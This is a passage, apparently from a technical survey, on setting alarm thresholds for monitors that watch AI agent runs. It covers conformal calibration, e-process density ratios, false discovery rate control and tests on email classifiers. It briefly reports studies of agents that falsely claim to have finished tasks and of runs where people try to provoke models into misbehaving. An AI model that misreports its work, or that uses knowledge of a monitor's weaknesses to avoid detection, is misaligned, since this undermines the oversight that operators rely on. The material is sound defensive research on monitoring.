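The loss must never increase as the threshold rises, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor halts any run it flags, and the loss is the amount of work a false alarm destroys. Raising the threshold may only delay the false alarm, so more work is lost. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with losses of this kind, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the budget. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any above it.

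Schirmer and colleagues' second version gives a high-confidence guarantee. It uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality to calculate an upper confidence bound on the any-alarm rate for each possible threshold, then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within budget. This inequality is somewhat looser than the exact binomial rule. With 100 benign runs, a 5% budget and 95% confidence, the exact rule allows the second-highest run maximum as the threshold, while Hoeffding–Bentkus allows only the highest.

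### Adding up the evidence in a run

A monitor that keeps only the highest score treats a run with one score of 85 the same as a run with ten of them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead combines all the scores so far into one measure of evidence. It is designed to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer, so successful runs replace benign ones and failed runs replace harmful ones.

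Let S₁, …, Sₜ be the scores of the first t steps. The measure is a density ratio,

Mₜ = f(S₁, …, Sₜ) / g(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where f is the probability density of those scores in failed runs and g is their density in successful runs. A ratio of 10 means that the scores so far are ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

Suppose a verifier marks each step as suspicious or ordinary, independently of the other steps. It marks 60% of steps as suspicious in failed runs and 20% in successful ones. A suspicious step then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the ratio stays the same on average.

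A process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has this property at every step is called a test martingale. Sadhuka and colleagues define an e-process as a nonnegative process that never exceeds some test martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at some step | successful run) ≤ α.

A gambling analogy shows why. Someone who starts with $1 and bets only at fair odds will end with no more than $1 on average. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20, the chance of getting there can't exceed 1 in 20, or the average would be more than $1. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor therefore raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. In the simple case, three suspicious steps in a row are enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This threshold needs no calibration runs and works for runs of any length.

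The density ratio is also log-optimal, meaning that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failed runs, no matter when the monitor stops. This suggests that the ratio will tend to reach its threshold quickly when a run is going to fail.

The Ville threshold is often stricter than it needs to be. If successful runs in the simple case last five steps, the ratio reaches 20 in only 1.2% of them, although the allowed false alarm rate is 5%. A threshold of 13.5 would catch more failures and still flag only 2.7% of successful runs. Ding and colleagues explain that the threshold 1/α guards against the worst possible e-process, which is rarely the one in use. They instead set the threshold from the ranked maxima of the same e-process in benign runs. This gives the usual average guarantee, but only for runs of the length used in calibration.

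### Calibrating an estimated ratio

In practice no one knows f and g, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio. For each step number t, they train a classifier (a simple logistic regression) to predict from the first t scores whether the run will fail. Bayes' rule converts its prediction into a ratio:

Mₜ = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a run a 50% chance of failure, the ratio is 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4.

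An estimated ratio is usually not a test martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Suppose that in the simple case, 20% of steps in successful runs are suspicious, but the estimate is 15%. A suspicious step then multiplies the ratio by 4 and an ordinary one by about 0.47. The average multiplier in successful runs rises from 1 to 1.18, and after 20 steps the expected ratio is about 26 instead of 1. The ratio could therefore reach 20 in much more than 5% of successful runs.

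E-valuator therefore treats the estimated ratio as just another score and calibrates a threshold for it:

1. Split the labeled runs at random into two halves, and train the classifiers on the first half.
2. For each successful run in the second half, calculate the estimated ratio at every step and record the highest value. Let n be the number of these runs.
3. Apply the binomial rule for a high-confidence guarantee to these n maxima. If there are too few of them, set the threshold to infinity.
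4. Raise an alarm as soon as the ratio in a new run exceeds the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting threshold has an any-alarm rate of at most α. Errors in the estimated ratio reduce the number of failures the monitor catches but don't affect this guarantee.

Sadhuka and colleagues also bound the average false alarm rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the operator draws a threshold whose any-alarm rate is at most α. Even if every other threshold flagged all successful runs, the overall probability of a false alarm would be at most α + δ. To keep this total within 5%, they set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%.

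This is an inefficient way to get an average guarantee. It requires at least 116 successful runs in the second half, while ranking the run maxima directly requires only 19. With 200 successful runs, the direct method uses the tenth-highest maximum, which gives an average any-alarm rate of 5.0% when there are no ties. E-valuator's settings use the second-highest, which gives a rate of 1.0%. An operator who only wants the average guarantee should use the direct method and keep the stricter rule for cases that call for high confidence.

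### Tests on reasoning and question answering

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with two tool-using agents and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. The scores came from either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each tool call, or a process reward model. Neither was a strong verifier, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70 across the six sets. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs, tested on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits.

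They compared e-valuator with several simpler rules. The raw verifier stops a run whenever its estimated probability of success falls below α. The PAC verifier applies e-valuator's threshold algorithm to the raw scores, without density ratios. Randomized Ville uses the threshold 1/α until the last step, where it multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, which is valid for an exact test martingale. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results with a 40% budget were:

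| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| PAC verifier | 12% | 36% |

Randomized Ville exceeded its limit on HotpotQA, MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, four of the six datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated density ratios. E-valuator and the PAC verifier stayed within the limit on all six.

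Converting the verifier's scores into accurate probabilities did not keep false alarms within the limit either. The paper shows why with an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports both figures correctly. Flagging only the runs whose chance of success is below 1% still gives a false alarm rate of about 50%, because the first group is so large that it produces about half of all successful runs.

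E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner. On MATH with a 30% budget, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Stopping runs early on MATH saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%.

Schirmer and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about e-valuator. They tested monitors on MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right, and scored each step with a newer process reward model. They compared both versions of their own monitor with e-valuator and with a variant that applies the plain Ville threshold, 1/α, to the estimated ratios. Every monitor kept its false alarm rate within the limit except the Ville variant, which exceeded limits of both 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. This variant also caught the most wrong solutions at low limits, but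 that isn't an advantage when it exceeds the limit.

Among the monitors that stayed within their limits, the high-confidence single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, after about half of the solution. On harmful text, e-valuator caught the most in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, while the single threshold caught the most in FineHarm, a set of single replies with harmfulness labels for each token. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. Detection came close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier's training matched the task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations, where a general-purpose safety classifier gave the scores.

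The researchers also tried using the model's own confidence in the words it produced, which needs no separate scoring model. With a budget of about 30%, monitors using this signal caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those using the process reward model caught more than 90%.

Chen and colleagues tested a different betting method on real software tasks. Their monitor learns a rule from past runs, such as "the agent repeats a failed action", and bets on how often the rule will apply. It needs one reference rate instead of a full density ratio. If at most a share ε₀ of benign runs has an expected rate above the reference, the any-alarm rate is at most α + ε₀. With settings that allow an any-alarm rate of 11%, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones (13.6%), and saved about a third of the tokens. The excess over 11% is consistent with the bound,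 because a monitor with a true rate of 11% would stop three or more of 22 successful runs about 44% of the time.

### Whether the density ratio is worth its cost

Sadhuka and colleagues' PAC verifier and the second version of Schirmer and colleagues' monitor are almost the same. Both apply a high-confidence threshold to each run's maximum raw score, with slightly different bounds. Yet one paper reports that this monitor performs clearly worse than e-valuator, while the other reports that it performs about as well.

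Part of the gap on HotpotQA probably comes from tied scores. The PAC verifier flagged only 12% of successful runs with a 40% budget. Without ties, the rule would flag about 28% on average, even with only 100 successful calibration runs. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its probabilities as text, and such scores often tie. E-valuator combines several scores through a regression, which separates many runs that would otherwise tie, so some of its advantage may come from finer scores instead of the density ratio. Ties are a less likely explanation on MATH, where the scores came directly from a model's output probabilities and e-valuator still did better.

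The papers also measure detection speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over only the failed runs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches extra failures late in the run looks slower than one that misses them, even if it catches the others just as early. A fair comparison would test the monitors on the same failed runs, at equal false alarm rates, and count how many each had caught by each step.

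Schirmer and colleagues say their approach can also control missed detections if it is calibrated on unsafe runs instead of safe ones. They present this as an advantage over e-valuator, which they say has no equivalent. But Sadhuka and colleagues mention that e-valuator users can swap the roles of successful and failed runs, although the swapped test would measure evidence that a run is going well.

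A single threshold suits the company in the running example better than e-valuator because its data requirements are easier to meet. E-valuator has to learn what the scores of failed runs look like. Failed runs are plentiful on mathematics problems, but the company may have only a handful of password leaks. E-valuator also uses half of the benign runs for training, while a single threshold needs only benign runs and can use all of them for calibration. E-valuator is better suited to an agent whose failures are common and easy to label, such as one whose code must pass automatic tests. The published comparisons are also less informative for low budgets. The smallest budget that Schirmer and colleagues report is 5%, and e-valuator's clearest gains came at 30% and 40%.

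An operator can also use an intermediate method, such as adding up the last five step scores. This sum increases when high scores persist over several steps, and it doesn't require a model of failed runs. Ranking the highest such sum from each benign run gives the same guarantee.

### Runs longer than the calibration runs

Using run maxima accounts for variation in run length only if new runs vary in the same way as the calibration runs. Suppose the company calibrates on runs of 20 steps and gets an any-alarm rate of 5%, and customers then start assigning tasks that take 100 steps. If steps are independent and later steps resemble earlier ones, a 100-step run is equivalent to five 20-step runs, so the any-alarm rate rises to 22.6%. For 200-step runs, it rises to 40.1%.

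With a single threshold, the false alarm guarantee fails if runs become longer. Schirmer and colleagues say an advantage of a single threshold is that the calibration data need not cover every length well, but this is true only of the computation, because there is no classifier to train for each step and the threshold can score a run of any length.

E-valuator also lacks a classifier for steps beyond the longest length at which its training half contains both successes and failures, so it reuses the last classifier for later steps. If that classifier keeps using the same early scores, the ratio stops changing and the monitor can't react to anything the agent does later. If it uses the most recent scores instead, each further step adds a chance of a false alarm that the calibration didn't include.

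Of these thresholds, only the Ville threshold covers runs of any length, as Ding and colleagues emphasize, but it requires an exact e-process. An operator with estimated ratios has to choose between the Ville threshold, whose assumption is then false, and a threshold that is valid only for the run lengths in the calibration set.

The simplest solution is to calibrate on benign runs at least as long as the longest run the agent is allowed. A run maximum never falls as the run continues, so if shorter runs behave like the opening part of these long ones, they trigger false alarms no more often. However, calibrating on long runs raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more harmful runs. Another solution is to divide long runs into blocks of 20 steps and calibrate on blocks, using one block from each calibration run to keep the examples independent. The guarantee then limits false alarms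 per block. A 200-step run contains ten blocks, so a company that wants to keep the chance of any false alarm in the run within 5% must limit the rate for each block to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 benign runs instead of 19.

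## Many runs judged against one calibration set

The bounds so far concern the chance that one benign run triggers an alarm. The company applies the same threshold to 50,000 runs a day, and its reviewers see a list of all the resulting alarms, some of which are true. The number of alarms depends partly on which runs happened to be drawn for the calibration set, and the share that are true depends mostly on how rare harmful runs are.

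### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the company calibrates on 100 runs, uses the fifth-highest score as its threshold and then monitors 10,000 benign runs. The expected number of false alarms is 10,000 × 5/101, or about 495. The true false alarm rate varies with the calibration set, following the beta distribution described earlier, and all 10,000 runs share the same rate. The count therefore follows a beta-binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 216, compared with about 22 for a binomial distribution with the rate fixed at 4.95%. Nine times in ten, the count falls roughly between 200 and 890.

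Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives this distribution by adding one run at a time. Suppose k of the first m benign runs have triggered alarms. The n calibration scores and m new scores divide the scale into n + m + 1 gaps, and the next benign score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Since r − 1 calibration scores and k new ones lie above the threshold, r + k of the gaps do too, so

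P(next benign run triggers an alarm) = (r + k) / (n + m + 1).

The probability of a false alarm on the next run starts at 5/101. If the first run raises a false alarm, the probability rises to 6/102, because the alarm is slight evidence that the threshold is too low. After 700 false alarms in 10,000 runs, it is 705/10,101, or 7.0%, and the original 100 examples have almost no effect on it. The company can therefore learn its true rate from the first day's reviews. The derivation requires only that the runs are exchangeable and that no scores are tied.

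Bates and colleagues show that when two benign runs are judged against the same n calibration runs, their p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), and so do their alarms. With 100 calibration runs, this correlation is just under 1%, but it applies to each of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 benign runs. The variance of the number of false alarms is therefore 99 times what it would be if the alarms were independent.

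An operator who overlooks this can misread a test. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing observed results with the theoretical distribution to find mistakes in the code. Suppose the company tries its threshold on 1,000 fresh benign runs and gets 80 false alarms instead of the expected 50. An engineer using the binomial distribution would calculate that this is more than four standard deviations too many and start looking for a bug, but under the beta-binomial the excess is an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations.

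More calibration data is the only way to narrow the spread in advance. Marques calculates that keeping the long-run rate within one percentage point of a 5% target with 95% probability takes 1,806 examples, and keeping it within half a point takes 7,278.

Sharing a calibration set also invalidates some ways of pooling evidence across runs. The company might want to know whether anything went wrong today, even if no single run stands out. Fisher's combination test can check for this by adding the logarithms of the runs' p-values, but it assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with large samples and three times as many new runs as calibration runs, a Fisher test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They also derive a corrected cutoff for the test.

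### What reviewers see when harm is rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Let π be the prevalence of harmful runs, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Take a monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and flags 1% of benign ones, and apply it to the company's 50,000 daily runs:

| Harmful runs | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
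|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 495 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

Both rows describe the same monitor with the same guarantee, but in the second row a reviewer reads about 125 harmless runs for each harmful one. Catching every harmful run would raise precision only to 1.0%. To make half the alarms true without losing any detections, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%. Calibrating a threshold that strict takes about 12,500 benign examples, even under the average guarantee.

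*PreAct-Bench* calculates the precision of language-model monitors at a prevalence of 8%, the rough share of malicious queries among real user requests and an acknowledged stand-in for how often models misbehave. At that prevalence, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of benign ones has a precision of 44%. A monitor counted as informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical runs and had a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven configurations in the main comparison met both criteria. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical runs but had a precision of 35%, and GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%.

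A monitor with 100% precision on a test set can still have low precision when harm is rare. If it raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with one harmful run in 10,000 and GPT-5.4's detection rate, precision would be about 2%.

### The false discovery rate

An operator can also directly limit the expected share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate (FDR). If a batch of runs produces R alarms, of which V are false, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as zero if there are no alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort.

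The usual method for controlling it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1995. For m runs and a chosen limit q:

1. Calculate a conformal p-value for each run and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Flag the k runs with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

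Suppose the company has 999 calibration runs and checks a batch of 20 new ones with q = 10%. The six smallest p-values are as follows, and the others are all above 0.10:

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Limit, qk/m | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 | no |

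The largest k that qualifies is 5, so the procedure flags five runs, including the third, even though its p-value exceeded its own limit. A p-value cutoff of 0.024 would flag at most 20 × 0.024 = 0.48 benign runs on average. Since five runs met the cutoff, an estimated 0.48/5, or 9.6%, of the alarms are false. The procedure picks the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most q.

The bound has a short proof when the p-values are independent. For a benign run i, Rᵢ denotes the number of runs the procedure would flag if pᵢ were zero. The procedure flags run i exactly when pᵢ ≤ qRᵢ/m. It then flags Rᵢ runs in total, so run i adds 1/Rᵢ to the false share. Because Rᵢ depends only on the other runs, the probability of flagging run i given those runs is at most qRᵢ/m, and its expected contribution is at most q/m. Summing over the benign runs gives an FDR of at most q times the benign share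 of the batch.

On a day without harmful runs, every alarm is false, so V/R is 1 whenever the monitor raises any alarm. The FDR is therefore the probability of raising at least one. With q = 10%, the procedure raises no alarms on at least 90% of such days. A fixed 1% threshold would produce about 500 false alarms on each of these days.

### Why the shared calibration set does no harm here

Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, so the argument above does not cover them. Bates and colleagues proved that the bound still holds because these p-values satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Under PRDS, learning that one benign run has a higher p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the rest of the batch. If a benign run looks unremarkable, the calibration scores probably came out high, which makes every other run look a little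 less suspicious too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show this concretely in a proof that adds one benign run, A, to the n calibration runs and ranks the rest of the batch against all n + 1. Those ranks depend on the pool as a whole, not on which member is A, so they carry no information about A's own p-value. Removing A from the pool then lowers the count by one for every run that scored no higher than A, which lowers that run's p-value by 1/(n + 1). The higher A's p-value, the lower its score and the fewer runs have their p-values lowered. So as A's p-value rises, the other p-values can only stay the same or rise.

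The result requires the benign runs to be independent of each other and of the calibration data, a stronger condition than exchangeability. *GridAnchor* applies the procedure to claims that AI agents make about a power grid. It acknowledges that independence is an idealization there, because the claims made at one step all describe the same physical system. It therefore uses the theorem to motivate the design and checks the error rate by experiment. The company would have the same problem if one customer submitted 300 nearly identical tasks in a day.

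The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with 1,000 calibration examples, batches of 1,000 and a 10% limit, the FDR for the set actually drawn exceeded 10% for 31% of sets. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues reduced this share to at most 2%, but detection fell from 56% of anomalies to 5% at 80% confidence and 0.1% at 90%. With 5,000 calibration examples, the ordinary procedure caught 61% of anomalies, and the adjusted one caught 52% at 80% confidence and 48% at 90%, so the stronger guarantee is practical only with plenty of calibration data.

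### The price in benign examples

To flag a single run, the procedure needs a p-value of at most q/m. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so

n ≥ m/q − 1.

A batch of 1,000 runs with a 10% limit requires 9,999 benign examples. With fewer, the monitor cannot flag a lone harmful run, however extreme its score. The company's 50,000 daily runs require 499,999 examples.

Fewer calibration examples are needed when several runs in the same batch are extreme. If k runs all outscore every calibration example, the procedure flags them when 1/(n + 1) ≤ qk/m, which gives n ≥ m/(qk) − 1. In the batch of 1,000, flagging two such runs takes 4,999 examples, flagging five takes 1,999 and flagging ten takes 999. Even if the whole batch is extreme, n must be at least 1/q − 1. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) describes a test of language-model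 judges in which the smallest possible p-value was 1/7, so the procedure could not flag anything at any conventional limit.

Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate how sharp the boundary is. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% limit, a perfect scorer finds all the harmful runs if there are ten. If there are five, it finds them only 3.1% of the time, because at least five benign runs must also beat every calibration score to bring the total to ten. Using 1,100 calibration examples lowers the chance to 2.4%, because benign runs are then less likely to beat them all. With 1,998 examples the chance is 33%, and with 1,999 it jumps to 100%.

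With realistic scorers, detection can still be close to all or nothing. In one simulation with ten anomalies in 1,000 cases and an AUROC of 0.99, the procedure made at least one true detection in 12.8% of batches. The share of batches in which it found at least half the anomalies was also 12.8%, to three digits.

An hour of the company's traffic is about 2,083 runs, so judging runs in hourly batches reduces the number of calibration examples needed to flag a lone harmful run from half a million to about 20,800. But a 10% limit on the share of false alarms in each batch does not limit the day's share to 10%. Suppose the calibration set is very large and five harmful runs, in five different hours, score higher than all the others. Judging the day's runs as one batch produces about 0.7 false alarms on average. Judging them in 24 hourly batches produces about 3.5, so roughly 40% of the day's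 alarms are false. Most of the extra false alarms come from the 19 hours with no harmful runs.

### Deciding one run at a time

Benjamini–Hochberg needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it cannot stop an agent that is about to send an email. Online methods set a p-value cutoff for each run as it arrives, using only earlier decisions. Many rely on alpha-investing, which Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, explain as a kind of wealth. The monitor begins with a small allowance, spends some of it on every run and earns more with every alarm. In the method called LORD++, the cutoffs α₁, α₂, … must satisfy

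(α₁ + … + αₜ) / max(1, number of alarms so far) ≤ q.

Until the first alarm, then, the cutoffs can add up to at most q. With 999 calibration runs, no p-value is below 0.001, so any cutoff smaller than that is useless. At q = 10%, this means at most 100 runs can have a usable cutoff. If none of them triggers an alarm, the monitor can never raise one, and the company would reach that point about three minutes into its first day. Each alarm allows at most another 100 usable cutoffs. To keep working when alarms are 10,000 runs apart, the monitor needs about 100,000 calibration examples, the same m/q as before.

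A fixed calibration set can also violate these methods' assumption that the next benign run has at most an αₜ chance of triggering an alarm, whatever has happened so far. Marques's formula shows that this chance rises after each false alarm. The online updating described earlier removes this problem if all the runs are benign.

Lu and colleagues use the reviewers' findings to recover some of the lost detection. When a reviewer confirms that a flagged run was harmful, the alarm was not false, so their method adds that run's cutoff back to the amount available for later runs, which raises their cutoffs. This works even if reviewers label only the flagged runs. For conformal p-values, they also update the calibration set as labels arrive and prove a bound on the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, rather than the average of the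 ratio of false alarms to alarms.

### Matching the error rate to the operation

A false alarm that blocks an action disrupts a customer's benign run, even if most of the other blocked runs were harmful. The per-run false alarm rate is therefore the right quantity to limit, with a fixed threshold that gives an immediate answer. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether a run is flagged would also depend on other people's runs. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one anomaly and its p-value fixed and changed only the batch around it. The procedure flagged the anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine benign cases in the larger batch with anomalies raised the figure to 69.9%.

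When people review flagged runs, the expected number of false alarms determines how many hours they need, and precision determines whether they keep finding the work worthwhile. A team with a fixed number of hours can read the highest-scoring runs each day. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that wrongly report having completed a task. A small classifier based on word frequencies ranked the runs, and reading the top 10% uncovered 72% of the false reports. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The best language-model judge uncovered 13% for the same effort. This rule fixes the workload but doesn't limit the share of flagged runs that are false alarms. The classifier's results imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false report. If only one in 10,000 did, nearly every flagged run would be a false alarm.

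An audit reviews a complete batch of logs, so it can use FDR control, which works well if auditors expect to find several cases and can tolerate a few mistakes among them. FDR control is too lenient if every finding has serious consequences, such as closing a customer's account. The auditor may then want to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, the chance that at least one of m benign runs exceeds it is m/(n + m), because the highest score overall is equally likely to belong to any of the n + m runs. Keeping that chance to 5% for 1,000 benign runs requires 19,000 calibration examples. The crudest correction, which divides the 5% equally among the runs, requires 19,999, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for large calibration sets no conformal threshold can do much better.

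## Tests on language-model classifiers and agent monitors

In the earlier tests by Schirmer and colleagues and by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitors with thresholds set from ranked scores stayed within their limits. Two other studies from 2026 had more problems. The classifiers in ConformalGuard, the email-screening study by Bista and colleagues, often produced tied scores. Gao audited monitors that had few independent benign examples, and one of them had a false alarm rate about twice its certified limit.

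### Three email classifiers

Bista and colleagues assembled 39,935 emails from four public collections of phishing, spam and legitimate mail, and scored them with three models. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 26,202 of the emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had no such training, only instructions to estimate the probability that an email was phishing. All three models are older, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well current models would do, but calibration works the same way with any scorer.

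The false alarm budget was 1%. The conformal method set its threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails. Three other methods used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and 2,037 malicious ones. The simplest chose a threshold on the raw scores that met the 1% target in the validation set. The other two rescaled the scores first, one with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant, and the other with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious ones.

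| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw threshold | Detection, raw threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude and GPT-4o, both rescaling methods gave the same results as the raw threshold. Neither method can reverse the order of two scores or separate emails that have the same score, so with 10 or 11 distinct scores they flagged the same emails. For BERT, isotonic regression slightly exceeded the budget, at 1.3%.

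The conformal threshold kept all three models' false alarm rates within 1%, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for a 1% budget. On GPT-4o's scale, one threshold flags 0.1% of legitimate mail and the next flags 1.5%, so its results are the same at any budget from 0.1% to 1%. Claude's results are the same at 1% and 5%, but its detection rate falls to 4.0% at a budget of 0.1%.

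### Why the raw threshold overshot

Claude's raw threshold had a false alarm rate of 4.0% against a target of 1%. This 3-point overshoot is too large to be sampling error, because with 1,705 legitimate emails, a threshold set for 1% typically misses by about 0.24 percentage points. The +1 in the conformal formula can't explain it either, because with 2,000 calibration emails it moves the threshold by one rank, or 0.05 points.

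Tied scores are a much better explanation. Claude's raw threshold appears to be one step below the conformal threshold on its scoring scale. About 0.8% of legitimate test emails scored above the raw threshold, and about 3.2% scored exactly on it. If the 99th percentile of the validation scores equals the raw threshold, the false alarm rate is 0.8% when the rule flags only higher scores and 4.0% when it also flags equal ones.

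According to the paper, the raw threshold had to keep false alarms to at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, which is 17 emails. But a threshold that flags 4.0% of legitimate mail would flag about 68 of them. Unless the validation emails were very different from the test emails, the results can't have come from the rule the paper describes. Most likely, the rule actually used set the threshold at a percentile of the scores and also flagged emails that tied with it.

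The results for the other models fit this explanation. GPT-4o's raw threshold for a 1% budget gave the same false alarm and detection rates as its conformal threshold for a 5% budget, which is the next step down. BERT, which has few ties, had no overshoot. Claude's result at a 5% budget fits less well. Its conformal threshold didn't move down a step, although the lower step flagged only 4.0% of the test emails. At least 5% of the calibration emails must have scored that high, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in twenty.

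Most of the improvement for Claude and GPT-4o therefore seems to come from not raising an alarm when a score equals the threshold, rather than from the conformal correction. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the test labels could pick a raw threshold that matches the conformal one. But a raw threshold that handled ties the same way would probably have matched it using only the validation set. An engineer whose judge gives round numbers should check whether the code compares scores with "greater than" or "greater than or equal to".

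### Averaging several scores

The researchers also had GPT-4o score the emails with some randomness in its answers, so that repeated scorings could differ. They compared a single scoring with the average of three, at the same 1% budget:

| Scorings averaged | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 28.5% |
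| 3 | 105 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

Averaging more than doubled detection without increasing false alarms. The finer scale of scores is probably only part of the reason. A single random scoring had 33 distinct values, compared with 10 with the randomness turned off, yet it detected only about half as many malicious emails (28.5% against 56.4%). Random variation can give a harmless email an unusually high score, which raises the threshold, and averaging reduces that variation. Averaging requires the operator to pay for three model calls per email.

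### Smaller calibration sets and rarer phishing

Bista and colleagues tested how many calibration emails are enough by recalibrating BERT on smaller samples drawn from the 2,000. The false alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every sample size, and its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. Detection averaged 98.8% with 100 emails and at least 99.4% with the larger samples.

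These results understate the risk with large samples. Samples of 1,000 from the same 2,000 emails overlap heavily, so they vary less than fresh samples would. The study lists a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000 because it had only one such set. If scores don't tie, the true rates for fresh sets of 2,000 would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. With 100 emails, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and by the earlier formula 37% of such sets give a true false alarm rate above 1%. The researchers recommend collecting at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything until then.

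About half of the test emails were malicious, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if only 2% were. Per 10,000 emails, BERT would produce 83 false alarms with its raw threshold and 58 with its conformal threshold, so the conformal threshold would save 25 reviews (95% interval 10 to 43). Precision would rise from 70.7% to 77.6%.

That interval doesn't show that conformal calibration would save reviews in general. On the test set, the raw threshold flagged 33 legitimate emails and the conformal threshold flagged 23. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the test emails while keeping both thresholds fixed, so it doesn't account for chance variation in the calibration and validation sets. That variation alone typically moves each threshold's true false alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points or more, nearly as much as the gap between the two methods. Both thresholds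 were set to target a 1% rate and stayed below it, so with fresh samples the raw threshold might have produced fewer false alarms than the conformal one.

### Calibrating on one source of mail and testing on another

The legitimate emails came from employees of the energy company Enron and from a public collection made for the spam filter SpamAssassin. Bista and colleagues calibrated on one source and tested on the other, again with a 1% limit on false alarms.

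BERT flagged 2.1% of SpamAssassin's legitimate mail (17 of 801 emails) when calibrated on Enron mail, and 1.1% when calibrated on SpamAssassin mail. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of Enron mail when calibrated on SpamAssassin mail, and 0.1% when calibrated on Enron mail. Claude flagged less than 1% when calibrated on either dataset and tested on the other.

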